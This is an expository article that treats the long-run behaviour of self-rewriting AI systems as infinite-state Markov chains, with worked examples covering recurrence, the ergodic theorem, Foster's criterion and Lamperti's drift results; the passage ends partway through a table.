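# Long-run behaviour of self-modifying and self-replicating AI systems as infinite-state Markov processes

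## How can an AI system that rewrites itself be described as a Markov chain?

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can change its own code or write its replacement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) gave an early mathematical description of a problem solver that can alter any part of itself, within the limits of what is computable, but only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Working systems test changes instead of requiring a proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) let coding agents edit their own source code, recorded how each version performed, and raised the success rate on 60 software engineering tasks from 40% to 56.7%. The edits changed only the code and instructions around the language model, which stayed fixed.

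Engineers can test a single rewrite before they accept it, but a long series of rewrites is harder to assess because each one also changes the program that will write the next. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question what such a system will eventually become and what goals it will have. Researchers have proofs about goal preservation for idealised agents and experiments over a limited number of updates, but nobody has settled whether systems still meet their safety requirements after longer sequences.

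A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends on its present state and not on how it reached that state. Mathematicians know a great deal about how such processes behave in the long run. To apply those results to an AI system that rewrites itself, one first has to define the system's possible states and the probability of each move between them.

### Designs, rewrites and the transition kernel

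An AI system's *design* is its complete program at one moment, including the code, any stored files, the numerical weights of any neural network, and whatever fixes the system's goals. A *rewrite* is one step of the process, in which a modified version or a successor replaces the present design. The *design space* is the set of all possible designs.

The design space is *countably infinite*, which means that its members can be listed so that each has a finite position. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a saved model together with the code that runs it is a finite string of bits, which can be read as a natural number. All such strings can be listed by length, starting with the two strings of one bit, then the four of two bits, then the eight of three. Alphabetical order would fail because, as a University of Washington lecture shows, the list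 would never get past A, AA, AAA and so on. The University of Illinois' *There are more problems than there are programs* proves that programs and integers are equally numerous, using in the second half of its proof the fact that every integer has a program that prints it.

Any actual machine has limited memory. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) calculates that roughly 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 programs fit into one terabyte. He still uses an infinite space of programs because the number grows with better hardware and he wants no upper bound on the complexity of what a system may design.

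The *transition kernel* is the rule that gives, for each design, the probability of every possible next design. Write P(x, y) for the probability that design x becomes design y in one rewrite. Because the space is countable, P is simply a table with one row per design, and the entries of each row add up to 1. (On the real line, say, every single next state may have probability zero, and one has to assign probabilities to sets instead, as Van Roy (2025), in *Dynamics*, explains.) If μₜ(x) is the probability that the system has design x after t rewrites, then

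μₜ₊₁(y) = Σₓ μₜ(x) P(x, y),

and repeating this step gives the probabilities for any later time.

In practice, a rewrite often has two steps. The current design produces a candidate, and a check decides whether the candidate replaces it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that modify their prompts, code and tools in response to failed tasks, with a validation rule that either adopts a candidate or leaves the agent unchanged. If x produces y with probability q(x, y), and the check accepts y with probability a(x, y), then P(x, y) = q(x, y) a(x, y) for every y other than x, and P(x, x) is the remaining probability. Harris regards q as a mechanical fact about the program and the computer that runs it, with pseudo-random numbers as the source of chance. In his model, humans instead control how much computing power each program's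 descendants receive.

A poor check does no harm to the description. It gives a different table, and perhaps a very different long run.

### What the state has to include

In a Markov chain, once the present state is known, the past adds no information about the next one. Van Roy gives an example of how easily this condition fails. A traveller moves through a network and at each junction picks at random among the routes that do not lead straight back. The odds of the next move depend on both the present junction and the previous one, so the state must include both for the process to be a Markov chain.

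Self-rewriting systems have the same kind of memory, but longer. In Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine, the choice of which agent to modify next depends on the tree of all agents made so far, their test results, and the remaining computing budget. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent that writes the modifications can access the entire archive of earlier agents and evaluations. Cai and colleagues describe agents that use observed failures and their interaction history. In each case, the probabilities of the next rewrite depend on more than the current agent's source code.

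The process can be described as a Markov chain if the state is enlarged to include everything that influences the next rewrite: the code, the archive, the logs and the remaining budget. A design therefore has to mean the complete program with all its stored files. The enlarged state space is still countable, since a finite archive of finite strings can itself be written as a finite string. Van Roy does the same for a story that a person and a chatbot write in alternating sentences, taking the whole text so far as the state.

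If the enlarged state includes an archive that only grows, the chain can never visit the same state twice, even if the agent's code goes back to exactly what it was. A "return" to an earlier design can then only mean a return of part of the state, such as the code without the archive, and that part alone may not be Markov. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations*, call the choice of state variables the crucial step in treating any computer model as a Markov chain. They also require the table P to stay the same from one step to the next, which is a further assumption about the world around a real system.

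### Closed sets, absorbing states and irreducible chains

Much of the long-run behaviour depends only on which entries of the table are zero. One design is reachable from another if some finite series of rewrites leads there with positive probability, whether that probability is one half or one in a trillion.

A set of designs is *closed* if no rewrite leads out of it. In a four-state example from Lancaster University's *Markov chains*, the states fall into two groups, {1} and {2, 3, 4}, and only {2, 3, 4} is closed. A chain that starts in state 1 may stay there for a while, but it never returns after leaving. In another Lancaster example, {1, 4} and {2, 3} are both closed, so the chain never leaves the group it starts in.

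A closed set with a single member is an *absorbing state*. A program that always writes an exact copy of itself is one. So is a program that crashes before it can write anything, if one counts the crashed system as staying where it is. (Harris avoids this case by defining his probabilities on the condition that a program returns some successor.)

A chain is *irreducible* if every state can be reached from every other, so that the only closed set is the whole space. This is a strong condition for designs, because it requires some path, however unlikely, from even the worst program back to the best. Harris instead assumes that designs form a tree that grows in only one direction, reasoning that systems which design ever more complex successors will practically never produce an earlier program again.

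### Wang's model of four programs

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, presents a model that includes all of these ideas and is small enough to work out by hand. The model has a finite set of programs, each with a score, where lower is better. The current program generates candidates until one has a lower score than its own, and that candidate replaces it. Wang grants that a program should in general be free to use the history of the process, but assumes for simplicity that it does not. Each program is then just a fixed probability distribution over programs, so the procedure is a Markov chain.

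His example has four programs with scores 1 to 4. Program 1 generates itself with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. Program 2 generates program 1 with probability 0.75 and program 3 with probability 0.25. Program 3 generates all four with equal probability, and program 4 generates program 2 with probability 0.58 and itself with probability 0.42. Once the score check has removed every move to a worse program, the transition matrix is:

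| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

In the second row, program 2 still generates program 3 a quarter of the time, but the check rejects it, so that quarter counts toward the probability of staying at program 2. Program 1 is absorbing.

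The expected number of steps to reach program 1, the best program, comes from solving one equation for each starting program. Let h₂ and h₃ be the expected numbers from programs 2 and 3. From program 2, the system takes one step and has a 0.25 probability of still being at program 2 afterwards, so h₂ = 1 + 0.25h₂, which gives h₂ = 4/3. From program 3, h₃ = 1 + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₃, which gives h₃ = 8/3. From program 4, the system can reach program 1 only through program 2, and the expected number of steps is about 3.057.

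The check saves time and also changes the system's long-run behaviour. With it, the system reaches program 1 and never leaves. If every candidate took over regardless of its score, the matrix would consist of the four original distributions and the chain would be irreducible. Program 1 would give way to another program in 3% of rewrites, and every other program would eventually lead back to it. The system would keep switching programs for ever, spending about 92% of its time on program 1 and the rest on the other three.

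So far the scores are arbitrary labels. Wang wants them to measure how good a program is at producing good successors, and he proposes using the expected number of steps to the best program. This is circular, because the expected number of steps depends on which candidates the check accepts, which depends on the scores. He avoids the circularity by fixing the scores one at a time, best first. Program 1 gets the score 0 and the rest start at infinity, so at first only moves to program 1 count. The expected numbers of steps from programs 2, 3 and 4 are then 4/3, 4 and infinity. The smallest, 4/3, becomes program 2's final score. Programs 3 and 4 may now move to program 2 as well, which lowers their expected numbers of steps to 8/3 and 3.057, and program 3 gets the score 8/3. Wang proves that the scores never fall as the procedure goes on, so later programs cannot change a score that is already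 fixed.

He then simulated the procedure on random collections of programs, doubling the size from 2 up to 2²⁰ (a little over a million), with ten repeats at each size. The first program generated every program with equal probability. Each of the others could generate only a random subset of 10 to 100 programs. The expected number of steps from the first program to the best grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs (a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation). Blind guessing among a million programs would take about a million tries on average. All 100 runs on one collection of the largest size found the best program.

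However, Wang computed all the scores before the simulations began, and he notes that this takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The result therefore suggests only that self-improvement could be fast if a system could reliably measure, with little computation, how well each program will improve on itself.

Moser and colleagues have proved that no such measure can be perfect once the programs are arbitrary. Suppose the score depends on what a program does when it runs, e.g. whether it ever halts and outputs 1, and some check always gives a verdict and accepts exactly the true improvements. One can then write a candidate that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. A randomized check also fails, even if it is allowed to err up to a third of the time. The argument doesn't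 apply to Wang's score because his list of programs is finite and he knows every distribution on it.

Systems in use have to estimate Wang's exact score. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the test results of an agent's descendants so far. On the 60 tasks, after they had removed the overlapping data, this estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with the best performance found among the agent's descendants, compared with 0.444 and 0.285 for the scores from two earlier systems. This is a real improvement, but the estimate is still far from the exact score. The remaining error matters in the long run because a state is absorbing only if the table gives zero probability of leaving it. In the four-program example, if the check let a worse candidate through once in a hundred times, program 1 would be replaced in about three of every ten thousand rewrites, and the chain would be irreducible again.

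### What a finite space guarantees

For a finite set of designs the theory has a complete answer, which Izquierdo and colleagues set out for computer models in general. The states divide in exactly one way into one or more closed classes and a remainder. Within each closed class, every state can be reached from every other. Wherever the chain starts, with probability 1 it eventually enters a closed class and stays there.

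From every state in the remainder, some path leads into a closed class. Since there are only finitely many states, there are a number of steps m and a probability ε > 0 such that, from anywhere in the remainder, the chain enters a closed class within m steps with probability at least ε. The chance that it is still outside after m steps is then at most 1 − ε, after 2m steps at most (1 − ε)², and after km steps at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

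Each closed class has exactly one *stationary distribution*, i.e. a set of probabilities π that one further step leaves unchanged:

π(y) = Σₓ π(x) P(x, y).

The number π(x) is also the fraction of time that the chain spends at x in the long run, once it is in that class. For an absorbing state, the distribution puts all its probability on that state. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) gives a less trivial example, in which a language model repeatedly checks and revises its answer to a problem and the only two states are "correct" and "incorrect". If a revision corrects a wrong answer with probability 0.10 and makes a right answer wrong with probability 0.05, the long-run share of correct answers is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or two thirds, whatever the first answer was. Each round multiplies the gap between the probability of a correct answer and two thirds by 0.85.

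A Markov chain can have a stationary distribution and still keep changing state. For example, a chain that alternates strictly between two states spends half its time in each, but its starting state determines its state at every step.

If a chain has more than one closed class, the starting state and chance determine which one it ends up in. Izquierdo and colleagues analyse two simple learning programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. Each program adjusts its tendency to cooperate in steps of one sixteenth. Full cooperation and full defection are both absorbing, and from one particular start the pair ends in cooperation with probability 0.635 and in defection with probability 0.365. If each program sometimes picks the wrong action, neither state is absorbing, and the chain has a single closed class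 whose stationary distribution concentrates on defection. As the error rate goes to zero, the share of time spent in full cooperation also goes to zero, even though cooperation was the more likely outcome from that start without errors. The absorbing states of an exact model may therefore poorly predict the long-run behaviour of a system with a little noise.

The guarantee fails when the design space is infinite. The proof requires a positive lower bound ε on the chance of entering a closed class, but with infinitely many designs those chances may get arbitrarily close to zero, or there may be no closed class. Harris gives the simplest case, in which design 0 always produces design 1, design 1 always produces design 2, and so on. This process has no stationary distribution π. No design produces design 0, so π(0) must be zero. Only design 0 produces design 1, so π(1) must also be zero. The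 same argument applies to every later design, so the probabilities cannot sum to 1.

A chain that can return to earlier states may also have no stationary distribution. Van Roy describes a queue in which, at each step, a customer may arrive and the server may finish with one. The queue can get from any length to any other, so the chain is irreducible, which would guarantee a stationary distribution if the state space were finite. But if customers arrive faster on average than the server can serve them, the queue grows without bound and no stationary distribution exists.

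## What can happen in the long run when the space of designs is unbounded?

Van Roy's overloaded queue grows without bound, but an irreducible chain on an infinite space may instead settle into a stable pattern of visits, as every irreducible chain on a finite space does. A third possibility, which occurs only on infinite spaces, is that the chain returns to every state again and again, but the average wait for a return is infinite. The three cases differ in whether a chain started at some state is certain to return there, and in how long the return takes on average.

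### Return probability and mean return time

Suppose a chain starts at state x, and let T be the number of rewrites until it first returns to x, with T = ∞ if it never returns. Let r be the probability that T is finite. The state x is *recurrent* if r = 1 and *transient* if r < 1. A recurrent state is *positive recurrent* if the average value of T is finite, and *null recurrent* if that average is infinite.

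Each time the chain is back at x, its past has no further influence on what follows, so the probability of yet another return is again r. As Kuntz (2020), in *Markov chains revisited*, proves, the probability of at least k returns is therefore rᵏ. If r = 1, this is 1 for every k, and the chain returns infinitely often. If r is less than 1, it shrinks to zero as k grows, so the chain makes only finitely many returns. The average number of visits, including the start, is then

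1 + r + r² + ... = 1/(1 − r).

A state with r = 0.999 is transient, although the chain visits it a thousand times on average before leaving it for good.

In a null recurrent process, every return takes a finite time, but the average return time is infinite. Suppose that the first return comes after exactly n steps with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), i.e. 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each term equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so the terms add up to 1 and the return is certain. Multiplying each probability by n and adding the results gives the average, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without bound. Half of all returns take a single step, but very long ones are just common enough to make the average infinite.

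### Why an irreducible chain has only one type

In an irreducible chain all states have the same type, so it is enough to examine one state, x. The proof divides the chain's history into *cycles*, each running from one visit to x until the next. Kuntz shows that if x is recurrent, these cycles are independent and have the same probability distribution.

Since the chain is irreducible, some path leads from x to any other state y without passing through x again, so each cycle has some probability ε > 0 of visiting y. There are infinitely many cycles, so infinitely many of them visit y, and y is recurrent too.

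By a similar argument, if one state has a finite mean return time, all of them do. Suppose a cycle from x back to x lasts m steps on average. The chain needs 1/ε cycles on average before one includes y, so it gets from x to y in at most m/ε steps on average. Getting back from y to x also takes at most m/ε steps on average, because a share ε of all cycles includes such a return, and if it took longer, the average cycle would last more than m steps. The mean return time of y is therefore at most 2m/ε.

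Without irreducibility, a chain can have states of different types. In Wang's example of four programs with a score check, program 1 is positive recurrent with a mean return time of one step, and the other three are transient. Kuntz proves that a recurrent state can lead only to states that lead back to it. A single irreversible rewrite therefore makes a design transient, even if the rewrite is very unlikely.

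In Harris's tree of programs, and in any system with an archive that only grows, every complete state is therefore transient. For such systems, the three types are informative only when applied to a summary of the state that can return to an earlier value, such as the program's size or the number of changes since the first version. The summary must also be close to a Markov chain.

### A walk that goes up and down

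Suppose we count the changes that separate the current design from the original. Each rewrite adds a change with probability p or removes one with probability q = 1 − p. At 0 there is nothing to remove, so the count stays at 0 with probability q. The count is then a Markov chain on 0, 1, 2, ..., and it is irreducible if 0 < p < 1.

Mathematicians call this chain the reflected random walk. It treats all designs with the same number of changes alike, which no real system does, but it can be any of the three types, depending on p. The University of Arizona lecture notes *Notes for Lectures 16 and 17* (2020) state that the walk is positive recurrent if p is below one half, null recurrent if p equals one half, and transient if p is above one half.

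#### With p = 0.4, the walk settles down

Between any two moves from level k up to level k + 1, the walk has to come down from k + 1 to k once. In the long run, moves in both directions are therefore equally frequent, and a stationary distribution π has to satisfy

0.4 π(k) = 0.6 π(k + 1).

Each level has two thirds of the probability of the level below it. Since 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ... = 3, the probabilities add up to 1 only if π(0) = 1/3, so

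π(k) = (1/3)(2/3)ᵏ.

The walk spends a third of its time at level 0, about 22% at level 1 and 15% at level 2. It can reach every level, but it spends less than 2% of its time at level 10 or higher.

To find the mean return time to 0, let h be the average number of rewrites the walk needs to get from level 1 to level 0. From level 2 it needs 2h on average, because it has to get to level 1 first and then to level 0. So h = 1 + 0.4 × 2h, whose only finite solution is h = 5. We know h is finite because each rewrite lowers the level by 0.2 on average until the walk reaches 0, and a walk that starts at level 1 can fall by at most 1 in total, so it needs at most 1/0.2 = 5 rewrites on average. Starting from 0, the walk makes one move, which takes it to level 1 with probability 0.4, and from there it needs another 5 on average. The mean return time is therefore 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, which equals 1/π(0).

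#### With p = 0.5, it always returns but spends almost no time at 0

According to the Arizona notes, a balanced walk that starts at level x reaches a higher level N before it reaches 0 with probability x/N, which is 1/N from level 1. The walk cannot stay between 0 and N for ever, because from any level in between it has a fixed positive chance of going up N times in a row. A walk that never returned to 0 would therefore have to reach every level N. The probability of that is at most 1/N for every N, so it must be zero, and the walk is certain to return to 0.

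The notes also show that a walk that starts at level 1 and stops when it reaches 0 or N lasts N − 1 rewrites on average. Removing the stop at N can only make the walk longer. The average time to reach 0 is therefore at least N − 1 for every N, so it is infinite.

The balanced walk's share of time at 0 over the first n rewrites is about 1.6/√n on average, which tends to zero as n grows. The walk behaves like a coin-tossing walk on all the integers if −1 counts as level 0, −2 as level 1, and so on. The probability that it is at 0 after an even number n of rewrites is therefore the probability of equally many heads and tails in n tosses, which is roughly 0.8/√n. For odd n the probability is almost the same. Adding these probabilities gives an average of about 1.6√n visits to 0 in the first n rewrites, and dividing by n gives the share of time.

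The time the walk takes to return to 0 varies widely. Half of all returns take a single rewrite, because the walk stays at 0. For large t, the chance that a return takes more than t rewrites is roughly 0.4/√t, so about four returns in a thousand take more than 10,000 rewrites, and about four in ten thousand take more than a million.

#### With p = 0.6, it eventually leaves for good

Let r₁ be the probability that the walk ever gets from level 1 to level 0. It can go down at once, or it can go up to level 2 and then come down two levels, so r₁ = 0.4 + 0.6r₁². This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The Arizona notes settle which one is right with the formula for reaching N before 0, which from level 1 is

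(1 − 2/3) / (1 − (2/3)ᴺ).

As N grows, this tends to 1/3. The walk therefore has a one-third chance of never reaching 0, and r₁ = 2/3.

Starting from 0, the walk stays there with probability 0.4 and goes up with probability 0.6. If it goes up, it eventually comes back with probability 2/3. The chance of ever returning is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, and the walk visits 0 an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times, including the start. The chance of at least ten returns is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But once the walk is at level k, its chance of ever reaching 0 again is (2/3)ᵏ, which is below 2% at level 10.

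The average numbers of visits to 0, including the start, differ more and more as the runs get longer:

| Rewrites | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 3,337 | 159 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 333,337 | 1,595 | 5 |

### The ergodic theorem

For p = 0.4, the stationary probability of level 0 was equal to one divided by its mean return time. The *ergodic theorem* states that both are also equal to the share of time that the chain spends there in the long run. If a chain is irreducible and positive recurrent, it has exactly one stationary distribution π. From any starting state, with probability 1,

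(visits to x in the first n rewrites) / n → π(x) = 1/m(x),

where m(x) is the mean return time of x. The same holds for averages of any numerical quantity that has a finite average under π. For example, the average level of the walk with p = 0.4 tends to 2.

*The Law of Large numbers for Markov chains* gives a short proof. The times between successive returns are independent and have the same distribution, so by the ordinary law of large numbers, the time of the n-th return divided by n tends to the mean return time m(x). The number of visits divided by the elapsed time therefore tends to 1/m(x). If m(x) is infinite, the same argument gives a limit of zero. The limit is also zero for a transient state, since the chain visits it only finitely many times.

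Positive recurrence is a restriction only on an infinite space. *Lectures on Probability Theory* (2020) proves that an irreducible recurrent chain has either both a stationary distribution and finite mean return times or neither, and that a chain with finitely many states always has both. The shares of time spent in each state add up to 1, so they cannot all tend to zero if there are only finitely many states. In the walk with p = 0.5, they all tend to zero because the walk spreads its time over more and more levels.

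If the chain is not irreducible, a single run and an average over many runs can give different results. *Ergodic Theorems for discrete Markov chains* (2017) covers this case. Suppose a state x is positive recurrent, with mean return time m(x), and the chain reaches it with probability f from the given start. In runs that reach x, the share of time spent there tends to 1/m(x), and in all other runs it is zero. The average over all runs tends to f/m(x), which may not describe any single run, such as the history of one AI system that rewrites itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example of Izquierdo and colleagues, the average share of time spent in full cooperation is 0.635, but in each run the share tends to either 1 or 0.

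The theorem also does not give a time by which the shares will be close to their limits. With p = 0.4, a walk that starts at level 1,000 takes 5,000 rewrites on average to first reach 0, and one that starts at level 1,000,000 takes five million. On a finite space, one could allow enough time for the worst starting state, but there is none here because a walk from a higher level always takes longer on average.

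### Periodicity

The share of time spent at a state can differ from the probability of being there at a particular step. The *period* of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to it. In an irreducible chain, all states have the same period, and the chain is *aperiodic* if that period is 1.

The walk defined above is aperiodic because it can stay at 0, which is a return in one step. If p = 0.4 and the walk starts at 0, the probability that it is at 0 after 1, 2, 3 and 4 rewrites is 0.6, 0.6, 0.504 and 0.504, and it keeps falling toward 1/3.

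If we change one rule so that the walk always goes up from level 0, every rewrite changes the level by exactly one. The walk can then return to 0 only after an even number of rewrites, so its period is 2. The mean return time to 0 is 1 + 5 = 6, so by the ergodic theorem the share of time at 0 tends to 1/6. But the probability of being at 0 after n rewrites does not converge, because it is zero for every odd n and tends to 1/3 for even n.

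*Long-term behaviour of Markov chains* lists three conditions for the probability of each state at step n to converge to its stationary probability: the chain must be irreducible, positive recurrent and aperiodic. *Invariant and Limiting Distributions* shows that aperiodicity is not necessary for long-run averages to converge.

In practice, periodicity is seldom a problem for systems that check their rewrites. If the check can reject a candidate at even one design, the system can keep that design for another step, which makes an irreducible chain aperiodic. Periodicity would matter for a system that strictly alternates between two kinds of rewrite, such as changing the code and changing the tests, because its state would always depend partly on whether the step number is odd or even.

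In null recurrent and transient chains, the probability of being at any given state at step n tends to zero as n grows, with or without periodicity. This is consistent with the certain return of a null recurrent chain, because the probabilities can tend to zero while their sum, which is the average number of visits, grows without bound. The balanced walk is an example, with probabilities that shrink as 0.8/√n.

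### What remains when every share of time tends to zero

For the walk with p = 0.5, the balance between neighbouring levels is 0.5 π(k) = 0.5 π(k + 1), so all levels must have the same weight. Infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1, so there is no stationary distribution. There is still a solution if the weights need not add up to 1. *Discrete-time Markov chains*, the first chapter of Norris's textbook, defines a *measure* as any assignment of finite, non-negative weights to the states, and a distribution as a measure whose total is 1. A measure is *invariant* if a further step leaves it unchanged. For the balanced walk, giving every level the weight 1 produces an invariant measure.

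Every irreducible recurrent chain has an invariant measure, which is unique up to a constant factor (Fernández, 2024, *Regenerative bootstrap for β-null recurrent Markov chains*). For any fixed state x, one such measure gives each state y the weight μ(y), the average number of visits to y between one visit to x and the next. These weights add up to the average time between visits to x, called its mean return time. If this time is finite, dividing the weights by it gives the stationary distribution. In a null recurrent chain it is infinite, so the invariant measure has infinite total mass. *Ratio Limit Theorems* (Freedman, 1983), a textbook chapter, deals mainly with this case.

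Although the weights no longer give shares of time, they still allow one to compare two states. The *ratio theorem*, which Chen (1999), in *How Often Does a Harris Recurrent Markov Chain Recur?*, takes from Meyn and Tweedie's textbook, implies that in any irreducible recurrent chain on a countable space, with probability 1,

(visits to y in the first n rewrites) / (visits to x in the first n rewrites) → μ(y)/μ(x).

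This works because the average number of visits to y per cycle is finite even when the average cycle length is infinite. The law of large numbers therefore applies to the visits over many cycles.

In the balanced walk, the time spent at level 7 divided by the time spent at level 0 therefore tends to 1, but the visits to level 7 are concentrated in a few cycles. To reach level 7 in a cycle from 0, the walk must first go up, with probability 1/2, and then get from level 1 to level 7 before returning to 0, with probability 1/7, so only one cycle in 14 reaches level 7. Once there, the walk again has a 1/2 × 1/7 = 1/14 chance of getting to 0 without another visit to level 7, so it visits level 7 an average of 14 times in that cycle. Averaged over all cycles, this gives 1/14 × 14 = 1 visit per cycle.

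The theorem also applies to two sets of states, as long as each has a finite, positive total weight. In the long run, the balanced walk spends ten times as much time on levels 0 to 9 as on level 0, although both shares of the total time tend to zero. If one set has finite weight and the other infinite weight, the time spent in the first becomes negligible compared with the time spent in the second. But if both have infinite weight, like the even and the odd levels, the theorem doesn't determine the ratio.

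These ratios take a long time to become accurate. Their accuracy depends on the number of completed cycles, which in a balanced walk grows only like √n after n rewrites. Fernández points out that the typical error therefore shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary averages. In the example of levels 7 and 0, the ratio is typically off by about 0.13 after a million rewrites and about 0.04 after a hundred million.

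The number of visits also stays unpredictable in a null recurrent chain, whereas in a positive recurrent chain one can predict it quite accurately. With p = 0.4, half of all runs of a million rewrites visit level 0 between about 332,400 and 334,300 times. With p = 0.5, the average is about 1,600 visits, but a quarter of runs have fewer than about 640 and another quarter have more than about 2,300. Longer runs don't reduce this relative spread. Fernández reports that no fixed function of n, whether n, √n or any other, can be divided into the number of visits to give a result that settles on a positive number with probability 1. Two identical null recurrent systems can therefore have very different histories, however long they run.

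The number of visits does not always grow like √n. Chen shows that for a balanced walk in two dimensions, it grows more slowly than any positive power of n. In three or more dimensions, the simple balanced walk is transient. A system with no tendency to move away from its original design may still never return to it, because it can change in too many directions.

In a transient chain the ratio theorem fails too, even if an invariant measure exists. For p = 0.6, the balance equation 0.6 π(k) = 0.4 π(k + 1) gives each level 1.5 times the weight of the level below, but the walk visits every level five times on average. From any level above 0, it either goes down with probability 0.4 and is certain to return, or goes up with probability 0.6 and returns with probability 2/3. Its total chance of returning is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, the same as at level 0. In any one run, the final numbers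 of visits to two levels depend on chance, and more time does not bring their ratio closer to any predetermined value.

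## How can one tell which long-run behaviour a system has?

In the up-and-down walk, p alone determines which of the three types the chain is, and one can solve for every return probability and mean return time. Most chains can't be solved this way, so mathematicians use tests that require only the average change in some numerical score of the design after a single rewrite.

### Foster's criterion

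Foster's criterion, which F. G. Foster published in 1953, is a test for positive recurrence. Give every design x a score V(x) that is never negative. Suppose there are a finite set B of designs and a fixed amount γ > 0 such that, for every x outside B,

Σ_y P(x, y) V(y) ≤ V(x) − γ,

and suppose the average score after one rewrite from any design in B is finite. If the chain is irreducible, it is then positive recurrent. Gamarnik, in *Computing stationary probability distributions and large deviation rates for constrained random walks*, calls V a Lyapunov function and B its exception set.

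From a design x outside B, the chain needs at most V(x)/γ rewrites on average to reach B, because each rewrite outside B lowers the average score by at least γ and the score cannot go below zero. From a design in B, one rewrite leads to a finite average score, so the average time until the next visit to B is also finite. Since B has finitely many members, these average times have a largest value, m. The visits to B form an irreducible chain on a finite set, which returns to any given member after a finite average number of visits. Successive visits are at most m rewrites apart on average, so the mean return time to that member is finite.

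For the up-and-down walk, the level can be the score. With p = 0.4, the mean step is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 at every level above 0, so the criterion holds with B = {0} and γ = 0.2.

The criterion also works in reverse, so every positive recurrent system has a score that proves it is positive recurrent, though that score may be unknown. One such score is V(x), the average number of rewrites needed to get from x to any one chosen design. Each rewrite lowers V by exactly 1 on average until the chain reaches that design. Wang's ideal score for his four programs, the expected number of steps to the best program, is an example.

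Sometimes the obvious score, the number of changes, needs a correction. Suppose a system alternates at random between exploring, when it adds 0.3 changes per rewrite on average, and cleaning up, when it removes 0.5. At each rewrite it stops exploring with probability 0.2 and stops cleaning up with probability 0.3, so in the long run it explores 60% of the time. The number of changes fails the test because it rises on average while the system explores. But if we add 1.6 to the score whenever the system is exploring, the average change in the score is 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.6 = −0.02 during exploring and −0.5 + 0.3 × 1.6 = −0.02 during cleaning up, so the system is positive recurrent.

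Lo and Wade (2015), in *Non-homogeneous random walks on a half strip with generalized Lamperti drifts*, give the general rule for irreducible systems with finitely many modes, provided that very large steps are rare enough. The rule uses the average of the modes' mean steps, weighted by the share of time the system spends in each mode. Here this average is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02. If the system explored 65% of the time instead of 60%, the average would be +0.02, and the system would be transient.

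### Tests for recurrence and transience

The chain is still recurrent if the score merely does not rise on average outside B, as long as only finitely many designs score below any given number. From a score of V(x), the chance of reaching a score of N before reaching B is at most V(x)/N, because otherwise the average score would have risen. That chance shrinks to zero as N grows. An irreducible chain also cannot stay for ever among the finitely many designs that score below N, so it must reach B. The level of the balanced walk, whose mean step is zero, is such a score.

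The matching test for transience uses a positive score U that gets smaller far away. Suppose U does not rise on average outside B, and some design y outside B has a lower score than every design in B. By the same argument, the chance of ever getting from y to B is at most U(y) divided by the smallest score in B, which is less than 1. For the walk with p = 0.6, take U(k) = (2/3)ᵏ. Its average after one rewrite from level k is

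0.6 (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.4 (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹ = (2/3)ᵏ,

so it stays the same on average, and the chance of getting from level k to level 0 is at most (2/3)ᵏ, which is the exact value found earlier.

A system whose distance from the original rises on average need not be transient if its steps can be very large. Suppose each rewrite restores the original program with probability 1/2 and otherwise turns x extra lines of code into 4x + 1. The average number of extra lines more than doubles with each rewrite and exceeds 500 after ten, but the system is at the original half of the time. If the original scores 0 and every other design scores 2, each rewrite of another design lowers the score by 1 on average, so Foster's criterion applies.

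### When the bias fades with distance

These tests leave out a common situation, in which the mean step tends to zero as the system moves away. John Lamperti solved the most important case. Let the mean step at distance x be about c/x, and let the variance of the step be about s². Lo and Wade state his result in a general form, which for a system with a single mode is:

- if 2c > s², the chain is transient;
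- if 2c < −s², it is positive recurrent;
- if 2c lies between −s² and s², it is null recurrent.

On the two boundaries the chain is null recurrent as well, provided that the approximations c/x and s² are accurate enough.

One can derive most of this by using a power of the distance as the score. For large x, the average change of xᵃ in one rewrite is about

(a/2) xᵃ⁻² (2c + (a − 1)s²).

With a = 2 this is 2c + s². If it is negative, the squared distance falls by a fixed amount on average, and Foster's criterion gives positive recurrence. If 2c < s², a small positive a makes the change negative, so the chain is recurrent. If 2c > s², a small negative a gives a score that falls on average and is lower far away, which meets the test for transience. If 2c lies between −s² and s², the mean return time is infinite. Lo and Wade derive this from a more detailed result, which implies that the chance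 of a return taking more than t rewrites shrinks roughly like t to the power c/s² − 1/2. For c = 0 this is 1/√t, as in the balanced walk.

In one example, the up-and-down walk goes up from level k with probability 1/2 + c/(2k) if k is at least 2, and with probability 1/2 from levels 0 and 1. Its mean step at level k is c/k, and its step variance is close to 1.

| c | Probability of going up at level 100 | Long-run behaviour |
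|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.495 | positive recurrent |
| −0.4 | 0.498 | null recurrent |
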